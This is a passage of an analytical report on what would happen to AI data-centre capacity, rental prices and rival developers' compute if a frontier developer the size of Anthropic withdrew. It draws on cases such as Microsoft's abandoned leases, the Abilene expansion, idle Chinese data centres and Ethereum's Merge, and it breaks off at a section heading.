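The H200s suggest how smaller users might get a share. A frontier developer rented the whole site when it badly needed capacity, then gave up one large group of older chips some months later. Smaller companies may be able to rent these chips at a discount. If this pattern is typical, they would eventually get part of a departing developer's compute, but only after its rivals no longer needed it.

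A developer's full withdrawal would be harder to absorb. Colossus 1 held about 280,000 H100 equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly 2% of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. Anthropic was using more than four times as much. Anthropic was also the buyer with the most urgent need in May 2026, so if Anthropic itself withdrew, the market would lose that demand, at least until its customers moved to other developers.

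SpaceX was also free to choose its tenant, because it controlled the site and owed no cloud company a minimum payment for it. It could have refused to rent to a rival and accepted a lower price or a longer search instead. A developer that rents its chips from Google or Amazon may not have that choice. SpaceX did not want to slow frontier AI, and renting to Anthropic probably sped it up, because Anthropic gained capacity for its customers and the rent helped pay for SpaceX's next data centres.

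## Data centre projects that lost one tenant and found another

Colossus 1 was full of working chips when SpaceX rented it out, but a developer that withdrew would also leave behind empty buildings, construction sites and plans. Half of what Anthropic has promised to pay, for example, is for leases that had not started by the end of September 2026. In 2025 and 2026, large customers gave up unfinished capacity on at least three occasions. Other companies took over much of it, in one case within about three weeks, and every known replacement was a hyperscaler, a neocloud or a frontier developer. These cases probably make unfinished capacity look easier to pass on than it is, because companies announce new tenants but rarely announce that a site has none.

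### Microsoft's dropped leases

Patel, Ontiveros and Barkin (2025), in *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze*, estimate that Microsoft took more than 60% of all newly leased, ready-to-use data centre capacity between early 2023 and mid-2024. It then stopped signing. The investment bank TD Cowen, whose analysts had questioned companies in the supply chain, drew public attention to the change in February 2025. According to Bisnow, the analysts found that Microsoft had:

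- walked away from at least five plots of land it had under contract
- let letters of intent expire on sites with more than a gigawatt of capacity
- abandoned negotiations on deals of more than 100 megawatts each
- terminated signed leases for almost 200 megawatts.

In March 2025, analysts estimated that Microsoft had abandoned more than 2 gigawatts of data centre capacity in the US and Europe over six months (Babu and Lamba, 2025, *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*).

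Most of those 2 gigawatts were not under lease. TD Cowen described them as "in process to be leased", according to Heatmap's *Why Are AI Stocks Falling Again?* (2025). Patel and colleagues found that they were letters of intent, which set out the main terms of a deal without binding either side, and that Microsoft kept about 5 gigawatts of binding leases. An analyst at Mizuho Securities, quoted by Data Center Dynamics (2025), called the February news "business as usual" for a company of Microsoft's size. The only published figure for signed leases that Microsoft ended is the 200 megawatts, a tenth of the 2 gigawatts reported.

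TD Cowen's explanation was that Microsoft had more capacity coming than it needed, mainly because it had decided not to support further growth in OpenAI's training. Quartz's *Microsoft is canceling data center leases, analysts say* reports that Microsoft gave "facility/power delays" as the reason for ending some leases. That may have been true, but it would also have been a convenient reason to give, because late delivery is one of the few grounds on which a tenant can usually leave a signed contract.

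Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a fuller account on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He said he didn't want Microsoft to become a host for one AI company or to "get stuck with massive scale of one generation" of chips, and he wanted more capacity outside the US. The first reason fits TD Cowen's account well.

TD Cowen's analysts believed that Google was taking over the abandoned capacity abroad and Meta the capacity in the US. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) adds Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon to the list. Nadella did not dispute a similar list when his interviewers put it to him. But nobody has published which company took which site, or at what rent, so readers cannot check whether all 2 gigawatts found a tenant.

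By the time of the interview, Microsoft was short of capacity again and was renting chips from neoclouds. Ontiveros and colleagues call this its worst option because it also has to pay the neocloud's profit margin. A developer that gave up its sites and later returned to frontier work could end up in the same position.

### CoreWeave's $12 billion option

Microsoft held an option to buy nearly $12 billion of additional capacity from CoreWeave. It chose not to use the option, and OpenAI took the contract instead, according to unnamed sources in Semafor's *Microsoft chose not to exercise $12 billion Coreweave option* (2025). Microsoft and CoreWeave declined to comment.

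Only the second half of this story has official confirmation. On 10 March 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion. It called the contract "net new" and did not mention any option that Microsoft had turned down. The similar amounts and the timing support Semafor's account, but they don't prove that OpenAI got the chips or buildings that Microsoft had turned down.

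A few days before the announcement, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was leaving some of its agreements with CoreWeave because of missed deadlines. CoreWeave replied that there had been "no contract cancellations or walking away from commitments" (Christy and Venugopalan, 2025, *AI firm CoreWeave denies contract cancellations with Microsoft*). This denial could be accurate if Microsoft only let an option lapse, since that breaks no commitment. TipRanks noted that a source told the Financial Times the decision was unrelated to Microsoft's wider change of plan.

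CoreWeave needed a replacement quickly. It was about to sell shares to the public, and Microsoft had provided 62% of its revenue in 2024.

Neither company has given the size in megawatts. The $11.9 billion would rent about 90,000 H100s at $3 per chip-hour for five years, roughly the average length of CoreWeave's contracts. Those chips would draw around 130 megawatts. Much of this capacity probably did not exist yet. In its share prospectus, CoreWeave (2025) reported about 1,300 megawatts of power under contract at the end of 2024 and a little over 360 megawatts running.

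In its prospectus, CoreWeave expected up to $11.55 billion of revenue from the OpenAI contract, $350 million less than the announced value. It was also issuing OpenAI $350 million of its own shares, so it seems to have treated the shares as a discount of about 3%. It is unknown whether Microsoft would have received better or worse terms.

OpenAI may not have been a new user. Microsoft expanded its computing capacity in 2023 and 2024 mainly for OpenAI's benefit, partly through contracts with CoreWeave. If Microsoft had planned to pass this capacity on to OpenAI, the new contract only removed Microsoft as the intermediary.

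### The expansion at Abilene

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, consists of eight buildings with about 1.2 gigawatts of capacity, which Oracle leases from the developer Crusoe. Oracle and OpenAI had planned to add 600 megawatts but never finalised the lease for the expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. On 6 March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* reported that they had dropped the plan after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs.

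Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect", but it defended only the existing campus and its wider agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, confirmed the central point, writing that the company had considered expanding the site and chose to put the capacity elsewhere (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*).

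The Decoder reports in *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas* that power for the expansion was at least a year away, and that OpenAI wanted to put Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, in a different data centre. The preference for newer chips is a weak explanation by itself, because Crusoe had not yet started the buildings and could have designed them for those chips, as it later did for Microsoft. The wait for power and the trouble over financing probably mattered more.

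Nvidia then reportedly paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit ($250,000 per megawatt) to hold the space and encouraged Meta to lease it, so that chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD would not go there. Meta did not take the site. On 24 March, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that Microsoft had agreed to rent it.

Crusoe (2026) confirmed the deal three days later. It will build two data centres for Microsoft, each with 336 megawatts for computing equipment, and a 900-megawatt power plant. Crusoe was already clearing the land, and it expects to power up the first building in mid-2027. The change of tenant may have delayed the project by only a few months, since OpenAI would have had to wait until about spring 2027 for power.

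If Microsoft filled both buildings with GB200s, they would hold about 320,000 chips, equivalent to roughly 810,000 H100s, or about two-thirds of the computing capacity Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. One company therefore agreed within weeks to take a site on the scale that a withdrawing developer might leave.

Crusoe could probably have found another large tenant if Microsoft had declined. In June, Meta signed up for about 1.6 gigawatts at other Crusoe sites in Texas and Missouri (Stan, 2026, *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe*).

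### The three cases compared

| | Microsoft's leases | CoreWeave option | Abilene expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 2 gigawatts of unsigned deals and almost 200 megawatts of signed leases | Nearly $12 billion; megawatts unknown | 600 megawatts planned for OpenAI, 672 for Microsoft |
| Reason for leaving | Less capacity needed for OpenAI; delays at some sites | Unknown; press reports of missed deadlines on other agreements | Late power, financing, changing needs |
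| Stage | Mostly letters of intent; state of construction unknown | Unknown, probably not yet running | No final lease; land clearing under way by late March 2026 |
| Replacement | Google, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| Time taken | Unknown; up to about six months for some sites | Days or weeks | 18 days from the first report to news of a deal, 21 to confirmation |
| Change in price | Unknown | Unknown; OpenAI received $350 million of shares | Unknown |

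The time taken at Abilene is a minimum, because the talks with OpenAI may have ended before the press found out. The missing prices are a bigger gap, because without them it is impossible to tell whether the new tenants wanted the capacity as much as the old ones had or the owners had to offer large discounts.

The departing customers all still needed compute. OpenAI moved its planned capacity from Abilene to other sites. When Microsoft stopped expanding for OpenAI, OpenAI signed contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and others. The owners were therefore looking for tenants while total demand was still growing. A developer that withdrew, by contrast, would put its sites on the market and also stop competing for other sites.

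### Passing on a site and passing on installed chips

A site with power and permits is useful to almost any company that builds AI data centres. The new tenant can choose its own chips, network and cooling, and it avoids the slowest steps in construction. Permits become more valuable when governments stop granting them, because a company that takes over a permitted site avoids the delay. Stan (2026) reports in *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision* that a state permit freeze in Texas could delay the final decision on Chevron's planned data centre for Microsoft until 2027.

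Installed chips suit fewer users than the buildings that house them. A new tenant has to accept the chips' age, memory, network and software, and the chips lose value as newer ones arrive. They are also the most expensive part of a data centre. Judging by the debt per megawatt at Anthropic's leased sites, the buildings at Abilene would cost about $7 billion and the chips up to $23 billion. Unlike a company that takes over a finished cluster, one that takes over only the site can put off the larger decision, which is about the chips.

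The main advantage of installed chips is that a new tenant can start using them quickly, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1. Abilene's new tenant, by contrast, will have waited more than a year for its first building.

Before signing a lease, a customer can leave at little cost, and the developer can redesign the site for someone else. Once construction is well under way, a new tenant gets its capacity sooner but has to accept more of the design decisions made for the old one. Nadella explained that the power and cooling each rack needs change greatly from one generation of chips to the next, so a hall fitted out for one generation may need expensive changes before it can take another. A site is therefore probably easiest to pass on after its power and permits are secured but before the builder orders cooling and electrical equipment for a particular chip.

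However, a site is easier to pass on only among large companies, because its next user must commit to a long lease and find billions of dollars for chips. A supplier can divide an installed cluster among hundreds of small customers, but it can do little with an empty site until someone pays to develop it. Small companies could benefit if a neocloud took the site and rented out the chips, and CoreWeave did take some of the sites that Microsoft gave up. But CoreWeave's largest contracts are with Meta and OpenAI, so much of that capacity may also have gone to large developers.

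### Sites without a tenant

Developers have good reason to announce a new tenant, as Crusoe did at Abilene, and to keep quiet about an empty site, because the news could worry their lenders and weaken their position in negotiations. Letters of intent are usually private, so outsiders seldom learn that one has expired. Even Microsoft's retreat became widely known only because analysts had asked its suppliers.

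News emerged in June 2026 that a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Cheyenne, Wyoming, had no user. Crusoe had been working on it with the energy company Tallgrass for an unnamed tenant. Crusoe said it had paused construction at the customer's request, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian report based on Bloomberg's coverage. Collins (2026), in *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data*, reported that the pause came after Crusoe had failed to win customers, including Google.

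The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If a customer asked for the pause, it may still want the site later. If Crusoe never had a firm customer, it started work in the hope of finding one. In either case, Crusoe filled Abilene within weeks, but a few months later work was paused at a site almost three times as large. Weak demand wasn't the only problem, because Crusoe had contracts for 4.9 gigawatts elsewhere.

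Even if all 2 gigawatts that Microsoft left unsigned found new tenants, adding Cheyenne to those sites and Abilene lowers the share of capacity with a replacement tenant from 100% to about 60%. The true share could be much lower or higher, since nobody knows how many other projects have ended quietly or found a tenant without an announcement.

Power and permits don't guarantee that anyone will use a site either. In 2025, Microsoft froze 1.5 gigawatts of its own projects even though, according to Patel and colleagues, the projects had secured power and all the necessary permits. Microsoft owned the sites and could hold them for later. If a developer withdrew, a hyperscaler that got the capacity back could also hold any part it had not finished building, and neither small buyers nor rivals would get that part.

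Microsoft was reviewing its projects again in November 2026. It was dropping some projects linked to the neoclouds IREN, Nebius and Nscale because it considered those projects risky, according to EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026). The neoclouds are much smaller than Microsoft, and rents for the newest chips had started to fall, so these companies may find it harder to replace a tenant than Crusoe did in March.

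## Capacity that stood idle: Chinese data centres and Ethereum mining chips

Spare computing capacity is not always put to use. In 2025, many of China's new AI data centres stood largely unused while Chinese AI companies were short of chips. In a single day in September 2022, the cryptocurrency network Ethereum stopped paying for mining, which had been the main source of income from millions of graphics cards. In both cases, much of the equipment suited few other users. A frontier developer's Nvidia clusters would be far easier to reuse, but they could still stand idle if the developer kept paying for them and nobody else was allowed to use them.

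### How much Chinese capacity was idle

In 2022, China's government launched a programme to build data centres in the west, where power is cheap, for users in the east. Three years later, thousands of centres backed by local governments had produced a glut, according to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025). Developing Telecoms, summarising the same report, says state investment in data centres rose about tenfold from 2023, to 24.7 billion yuan ($3.4 billion) in 2024. More than 100 projects collapsed that year because they were not financially viable.

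Several percentages have circulated since, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Use of ordinary processors in privately held servers | State Information Centre, reported in 2024 |
| 20% to 30% | Use at the emptiest data centres of all kinds | Reuters, 2025 |
| About 30% | Average use at AI data centres | The server maker Inspur, reported in 2026 |
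| 36.8% | Share of available AI chip-hours used in 2025 | CAICT, a state think tank |
| 71.4% | Share of data centre racks filled in June 2026 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |

The lowest figure, from The Star's *Tech war* (2024), is not about AI chips. The Inspur and CAICT figures are, and both come from a Chinese column, Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), which doesn't explain how Inspur measured use. Inspur's 30% would mean most of the chips were idle if it measured hours, but would only be mediocre if it measured speed. Even a good training cluster reaches only 40% to 50% of its chips' theoretical speed, according to CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025).

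CAICT's figure of 36.8% is clearer but covers only part of the country. It means that 1.4 billion of 3.8 billion available chip-hours were used. About 430,000 chips would provide 3.8 billion hours in a year, but Chinese buyers acquired more than 2.7 million AI chips in 2024 alone, so the count probably leaves out most of the chips that large technology companies keep for themselves. Alibaba's chief executive says hardly any of Alibaba's chips stand idle. The 2.4 billion unused hours equal about 270,000 chips idle all year. Even if every one were as fast as an H100, their combined capacity would be roughly that of Colossus 1, or less than a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

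The official 71.4% is the share of racks that hold equipment, going by the Chinese term in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (Zhou and Tang, 2026). The English version, Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), calls it a "utilization rate", which is easy to misread because installed equipment can be idle. If 71% of the space had chips in it, customers had rented 70% of those chips, and the rented chips were busy 60% of the time, overall use would be about 30%. The ministry's and Inspur's figures could therefore both be right.

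### Why the centres stood empty

Many local governments built data centres before they had customers. According to Huxiu's column, officials are judged on the money invested, the racks installed and the computing capacity completed, whereas companies care about what it costs to run a model. Of China's 293 larger cities, 119 named AI as a priority in their latest five-year plans, and one county in Shandong planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. These incentives explain the overbuilding, but not why companies that were short of chips failed to rent the surplus.

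The type of chip explains that better. In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, Liang (2026) describes a shortage of advanced chips alongside unused low-end and mid-range ones. She attributes the unused capacity to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between buyers and sellers. Chinese developers have also rented better chips in South East Asia, which they would be unlikely to do if the empty centres at home could handle the same work.

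Some of the "idle capacity" has no chips installed. Huxiu describes a new hall in western China, designed for 100,000 Chinese-made chips, with less than 20% of its racks filled. SMIC, China's largest chip maker, could produce about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, while demand is at least 4.2 million, so some of these halls may lack chips as well as customers.

Many local centres are also too small for frontier training. CAICT estimates that training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes a cluster of at least 10,000 chips. A typical small centre provides about 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second), equivalent to about 100 H100s, or a fifth of one of the 512-chip parcels considered earlier. Such a centre can still adapt small models and run finished ones, and some small centres are busy. One in the county-level city of Lichuan, in Hubei, was more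 than 80% full three months after it opened, and one in Ningbo also reports more than 80% use. CAICT picked these as success stories, so they are probably not typical.

The remoteness of some data centres was probably a lesser problem. Distance delays each response, which matters for some services but hardly for training. A Shenzhen start-up, for example, trained its model on chips in Guizhou, hundreds of kilometres away. Only about a third of China's AI capacity is in the west, according to ITHome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). Cheap power and proximity to Beijing have attracted large technology companies to Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia.

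### Pooling the surplus

The government responded in 2025 by restricting construction and trying to sell the unused capacity. According to BTW Media, the state planning agency set minimum levels of use and barred local governments from small projects. The industry ministry began working with the three state telecoms companies on a national network to sell spare compute. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* identified two obstacles: delay on long connections and the mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, which run on different software.

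CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) describes how the network should work. Every block of compute gets a digital label with its type, location and current load. When a customer submits a job, scheduling software sends it to a suitable block. The government wants the standards and the main platforms in place by the end of 2026, and nearly all public computing capacity connected by 2028.

By April 2026 the national platform had gathered more than 100,000 petaflops, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s and less than 5% of the AI capacity China reported in June. A database that shows the state of each centre in real time covers much more, 70% of the country's computing resources. It locates idle chips but doesn't make them useful to anyone, and the head of the laboratory behind it calls it the first of three stages.

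The few sales results that the regional platforms have published are small. Wuxi's platform combines 20 centres, with a total capacity equivalent to about 3,600 H100s. By late 2025 it had served 17 companies and arranged deals worth 24 million yuan ($3.3 million). Even at $1 per chip-hour, a full year's use of that capacity would bring in $31 million. The platform had clearly not filled the centres, but they may also sell directly to customers, so these figures don't prove that nine-tenths of the capacity was idle. In Sichuan, China Mobile connected the equivalent of about 540 H100s and found a little over ten customers.

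Better networks may make the distance between data centres less of a problem, but they don't fix incompatible chips. China Unicom trained a model across sites up to 300 kilometres apart at more than 95% of the speed of a single cluster.

The surplus has persisted despite a boom in demand. China's AI capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026, and its models were processing 140 trillion tokens a day by March, up from 100 trillion at the end of 2025. Yet in November a Shanghai data centre manager, quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, said that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time". Nearly 400 more AI data centres were planned or under construction. The persistent surplus is the best evidence that a general shortage of compute will not by itself fill every data centre.

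### The day Ethereum stopped paying miners

Until September 2022, Ethereum paid miners to run calculations that protected its record of transactions from tampering. Most miners used graphics cards, the kind of chip gamers buy. On 15 September, a change called the Merge transferred this job to people who put up their own coins as a deposit, and miners could no longer earn anything from it with their cards.

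Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* estimated the number of graphics cards from the network's total speed, about 900 trillion calculations ("hashes") a second. It would take 9.5 million of Nvidia's RTX 3080, a powerful gaming card, to reach that speed. Many miners used older, slower cards, so the true number was probably nearer 20 million. The data company CryptoQuant, cited by CryptoNewz, valued the cards that stopped mining at $8.1 billion, or about $400 each if there were 20 million.

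Some miners switched to other cryptocurrencies, which could not support many of them. Each cryptocurrency network pays out a roughly fixed number of coins a day, so every new card lowers the income of the rest. The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* reports that mining power on Ethereum Classic rose by as much as 280% in a day. Each card there would have earned about a quarter as much as before. Ethan Vera, an executive at a mining company, had predicted that other networks could take about 100 trillion hashes a second, a ninth of Ethereum's total. After the change, he said that even new cards on electricity costing less than 3 cents per kilowatt-hour lost money on Ethereum Classic, and that 20% to 30% of miners had shut down.

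Second-hand prices fell mostly before the Merge, because miners had known for years that it was coming. PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* reports that many cards halved in price during 2022 as miners stopped buying new ones and sold some of their own. The low prices helped gamers, who probably bought many of the cards.

There is no reliable estimate of how many Ethereum mining chips went into AI or other computing. The best-known example is CoreWeave, which began as an Ethereum miner. According to a blog on Hashnode, cloud computing provided 14% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2021, and the company aimed to get 50% from high-performance computing by the end of 2022. But its business now relies on data centre chips such as the H100, and its experience of running large numbers of chips was probably worth more to it than the old mining cards.

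### Why mining cards made poor AI clusters

In theory, the miners had a lot of AI compute. An RTX 3080 has about 12% of an H100's peak speed for 8-bit operations, so 9.5 million of them would equal about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, nearly as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The real total was lower because many older cards lack the circuits that make the RTX 3080 fast at AI work, and even the best cards had other limits.

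- **Memory:** The standard RTX 3080 has 10 gigabytes, enough for mining. A trillion-parameter model that fits on 13 H100s would need at least 100 of these cards.
- **Networking:** Each mining card works alone, so miners typically attached six or more to a cheap computer through slow connectors that carry about 1 gigabyte a second. Direct links between H100s carry up to 900.
- **Housing:** Most of the network consisted of small-scale miners, as The Block noted. Cards in garages and sheds lacked the cooling, reliable power and fast internet that business customers expect. Nvidia's licence for its gaming-card software also forbade use in data centres, except for cryptocurrency work.

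A company could have bought the cards cheaply, but it would still have had to pay for proper servers, a network and a building. Those costs are harder to justify for a card with 10 gigabytes of memory than for a new data centre chip.

Demand was also low, because the Merge came eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and few companies were looking for chips to run language models. Some of the newer cards might have been used for AI a year later.

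### Conditions that leave capacity without a user

| | Chinese data centres | Ethereum mining cards |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 270,000 idle chips in CAICT's partial count | Roughly 10 to 20 million cards |
| Suddenness | Built up over several years | One day, after years of warning |
| Equipment | Often low-end chips with incompatible software, in small centres; some halls nearly empty | Gaming cards with little memory and slow links |
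| Demand at the time | High for advanced chips, low for the rest | Falling for mining, still small for AI |

Owners retire chips for good when even the most profitable remaining use earns less than the chips cost to run, as happened with many mining cards. A frontier developer's clusters are far from that point. An H100 and its share of the server use about 1,450 watts, which costs 15 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. In October 2026 an H100 rented for about $2.74 an hour. Rents could fall by 80% and still cover the electricity more than three times over. Many owners could no longer repay their loans at that price, but their creditors would have good reason to keep the chips running.

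Equipment would be a smaller problem too. Nvidia's data centre chips have plenty of memory and run the software that most developers use. Dividing a large cluster among small customers is also easier than combining hundreds of small centres into a large one. Amazon's and Google's own chips are more like the Chinese ones, but both companies have the engineers and customers to keep them in use.

Unfinished sites are at greater risk of standing idle. A developer that withdrew could leave behind buildings without chips, like the hall in western China, or half-built projects, like one in Guangzhou where work stopped in early 2026 because the money ran out. Large companies have quickly taken over some such sites, but only while those companies were expanding.

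Ethereum's miners also lost the same income all at once, so they had to compete for the same few alternatives. One developer's withdrawal would not create that competition if its rivals still wanted more chips. If demand for AI fell across the industry, however, developers would be in the miners' position, and rents would fall much further than after a single withdrawal.

The Chinese centres also show that owners don't always try hard to fill their capacity. Local officials got credit for building the centres whether or not anyone used them. A private supplier with loans to repay has a stronger motive to find customers, but that motive weakens if a developer keeps paying for chips it leaves idle. If the contract also ruled out other users, modern clusters could stand unused during a shortage until the supplier and the developer agreed to let others in.

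## A worked example: what happens to the compute if a developer of Anthropic's size withdraws

If Anthropic had given up all its compute at the end of 2025, the industry would have added that much new capacity in about 24 days. The price of compute might have fallen by 7% to 14% across the whole market, and by much more for chips open to new renters. The effect on frontier AI is harder to estimate because it depends on how much of the released compute rival developers would have taken. A simple model gives about 40%, but recent contracts suggest a much higher share.

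### The argument over pausing alone

Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but it sees much less value in pausing alone. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. It also warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up as a result.

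In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development alone if it thought its models were unsafe, except when it has a substantial lead. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, defended the change in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. He said that staying at the frontier lets Anthropic do safety research, and that it would have no real credibility on AI risk if it stopped training while others went ahead. Anthropic said it "cannot" commit to such steps alone, but Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, thought "will not" was more accurate.

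Anthropic's chief executive has since called for slower progress but not a halt. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training". His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but concedes that a company in the lead also accelerates the field.

Critics answer that a lone pause can be temporary and conditional. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a developer stop its frontier training, move its staff to safety research and products, and resume if nobody else follows. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations. The pause would be meant to buy time and show China that the US is serious.

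Some supporters of a global pause still oppose stopping alone. As summarised in Mowshowitz (2026), *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that careful companies that stop regardless of what others do would leave the world worse placed if the race continued. Mowshowitz expects that reasonable versions of the strategy would help even if the race continued, but is unsure.

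These arguments combine claims about politics, staff, revenue and compute. There is little evidence for or against the political claim that governments and rivals would respond to a pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that frontier development did not slow around the time of Anthropic's June statement and that the US government gave the statement no official support. But Anthropic had not paused, and it released a new model five days after the statement, so the episode is little evidence of how others would respond to a pause.

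Staff may matter as much as chips. If a developer dismissed its researchers, rivals could hire them. In Irving's version, the developer avoids this by giving them other work.

Rivals that took over Anthropic's customers could spend the revenue on chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year, and serving customers had cost it about 15% of revenue in the first half. If every customer moved to a rival at the same prices and costs, the rivals would have about $58 billion a year left after serving them. At an assumed $2 per H100e-hour, that is enough to rent 3.3 million H100e, nearly three times what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The rivals would gain this money gradually if Anthropic kept selling its existing models, and all at once if it closed.

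The claim about compute is that rivals could develop AI faster by using the chips a developer left behind. Anthropic didn't discuss this in its June statement, but the available data are enough for a rough calculation.

### How long growth takes to match the released compute

The calculation uses Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, slightly rounded, and makes three assumptions:

- Anthropic uses 1.2 million H100e and stops using all of it at once.
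- The world has 16 million H100e running, so Anthropic's share, *s*, is 7.5%.
- World capacity triples every year at a steady rate.

After *t* years, the world has 16 × 3^*t* million H100e. The capacity added since the withdrawal equals what Anthropic released when 3^*t* = 1 + *s*, so *t* = ln(1 + *s*) / ln 3. If *s* is 7.5%, *t* is 0.0723 / 1.0986 = 0.066 years, or 24 days.

When the developer withdraws, other users gain the chips it releases on top of normal growth. Their compute rises at once from 14.8 million to 16 million H100e, an increase that would otherwise take about 26 days.

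That head start would grow if Anthropic's compute would otherwise have expanded faster than the world's. If it would have quadrupled each year, Anthropic's share would have been 10% after one year and 13% after two. The other users would then be 35 days ahead after one year and 48 days ahead after two, provided that the industry still built everything it would have built for Anthropic.

Slower growth would lengthen the 24 days only moderately. Epoch AI notes that hyperscalers have been raising capital spending by about 70% a year while chips become roughly 30% more cost-effective, which suggests that capacity grows two- to threefold a year. If it only doubled each year, the industry would need 38 days to add 1.2 million H100e.

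Moving a new user in may take longer than that. SpaceX took about two months to hand over the capacity that Anthropic first rented from it. If the world's compute tripled every year, it would grow by 3.2 million H100e in two months, from the original 16 million. That increase is almost three times the amount released.

### How far the price would fall

A sudden release of chips should also make compute cheaper. How far the price falls depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. A 1% fall in price leads buyers to rent about 1% more compute if *e* is 1, but only about 0.5% more if *e* is 0.5.

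Suppose for the moment that supply is fixed and *e* is the same at every price. Once Anthropic has left, the remaining buyers want only 1 − *s* of the total at the old price, so the price must fall until they want all of it. If *p* is the new price divided by the old one, then (1 − *s*) × *p*^(−*e*) = 1, which gives *p* = (1 − *s*)^(1/*e*).

With *s* at 7.5%, the price falls by 7.5% if *e* is 1 and by 14% if *e* is 0.5. An H100 that rented for $2.74 an hour would cost $2.53 or $2.34, respectively. Both falls are much smaller than the 38% rise in one-year rents between October 2025 and March 2026.

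The true value of *e* is unknown. Rents and the amount of compute in use both rose in early 2026 because buyers wanted more at any given price, so those months don't show how buyers respond to price alone.

The world total may also overstate the market. Much of the world's compute runs its owners' own services, such as Meta's advertising systems, and those owners may not want Anthropic's chips at any likely price. If only a fifth of running compute, or 3.2 million H100e, is open to new renters, and that fifth includes Anthropic's 1.2 million, Anthropic's share of this narrower market is 37.5%. The other users have 2 million H100e and would have to expand by 60% to take over Anthropic's compute.

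The price would then fall by 37.5% if *e* is 1 and by 61% if *e* is 0.5. Even after the larger fall, an H100 would rent for about $1.07 an hour, seven times the cost of its electricity, so owners would keep it running.

If a developer withdrew during a shortage, the price of compute might hardly move at first. When providers sell out without raising prices enough to balance the market, some buyers are left waiting for chips at the current price. If buyers wanted 10% more compute than existed, and Anthropic then released 7.5%, the others could take all of it without a price cut. In spring 2026, when half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked had no H100s or H200s left, a withdrawal would probably have reduced the number of buyers waiting before it lowered rental prices.

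### The same calculation for late 2026

Anthropic and the market were both much larger by late 2026. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. It inferred that their compute would roughly quadruple again, and expected world capacity to roughly triple. At those rates, Anthropic would have 4.8 million of the world's 48 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or 10%.

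Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller share. It spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, which at $2 per H100e-hour would have been enough to rent about 2.2 million H100e for the whole quarter. That is about 7% of the 32 million that would have been running in mid-August. Anthropic has added capacity since, including at SpaceX, but 10% is probably in the upper half of the plausible range.

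| Market | Anthropic's share | Time for growth to add the same amount | Fall in price if *e* = 1 | Fall in price if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All running compute, end of 2025 | 7.5% | 24 days | 7.5% | 14% |
| All running compute, end of 2026 | 10% | 32 days | 10% | 19% |
| Narrow rental market, end of 2025 | 37.5% | 106 days | 37.5% | 61% |
| Narrow rental market, end of 2026 | 50% | 135 days | 50% | 75% |

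The narrow market is again a fifth of the total and triples every year. In the last row, the remaining users would have to double their compute to take everything Anthropic released. Few small companies could do that within months. The owners would probably turn to large developers long before rents fell by 75%, and those developers' demand would limit the fall.

### How much rivals would take

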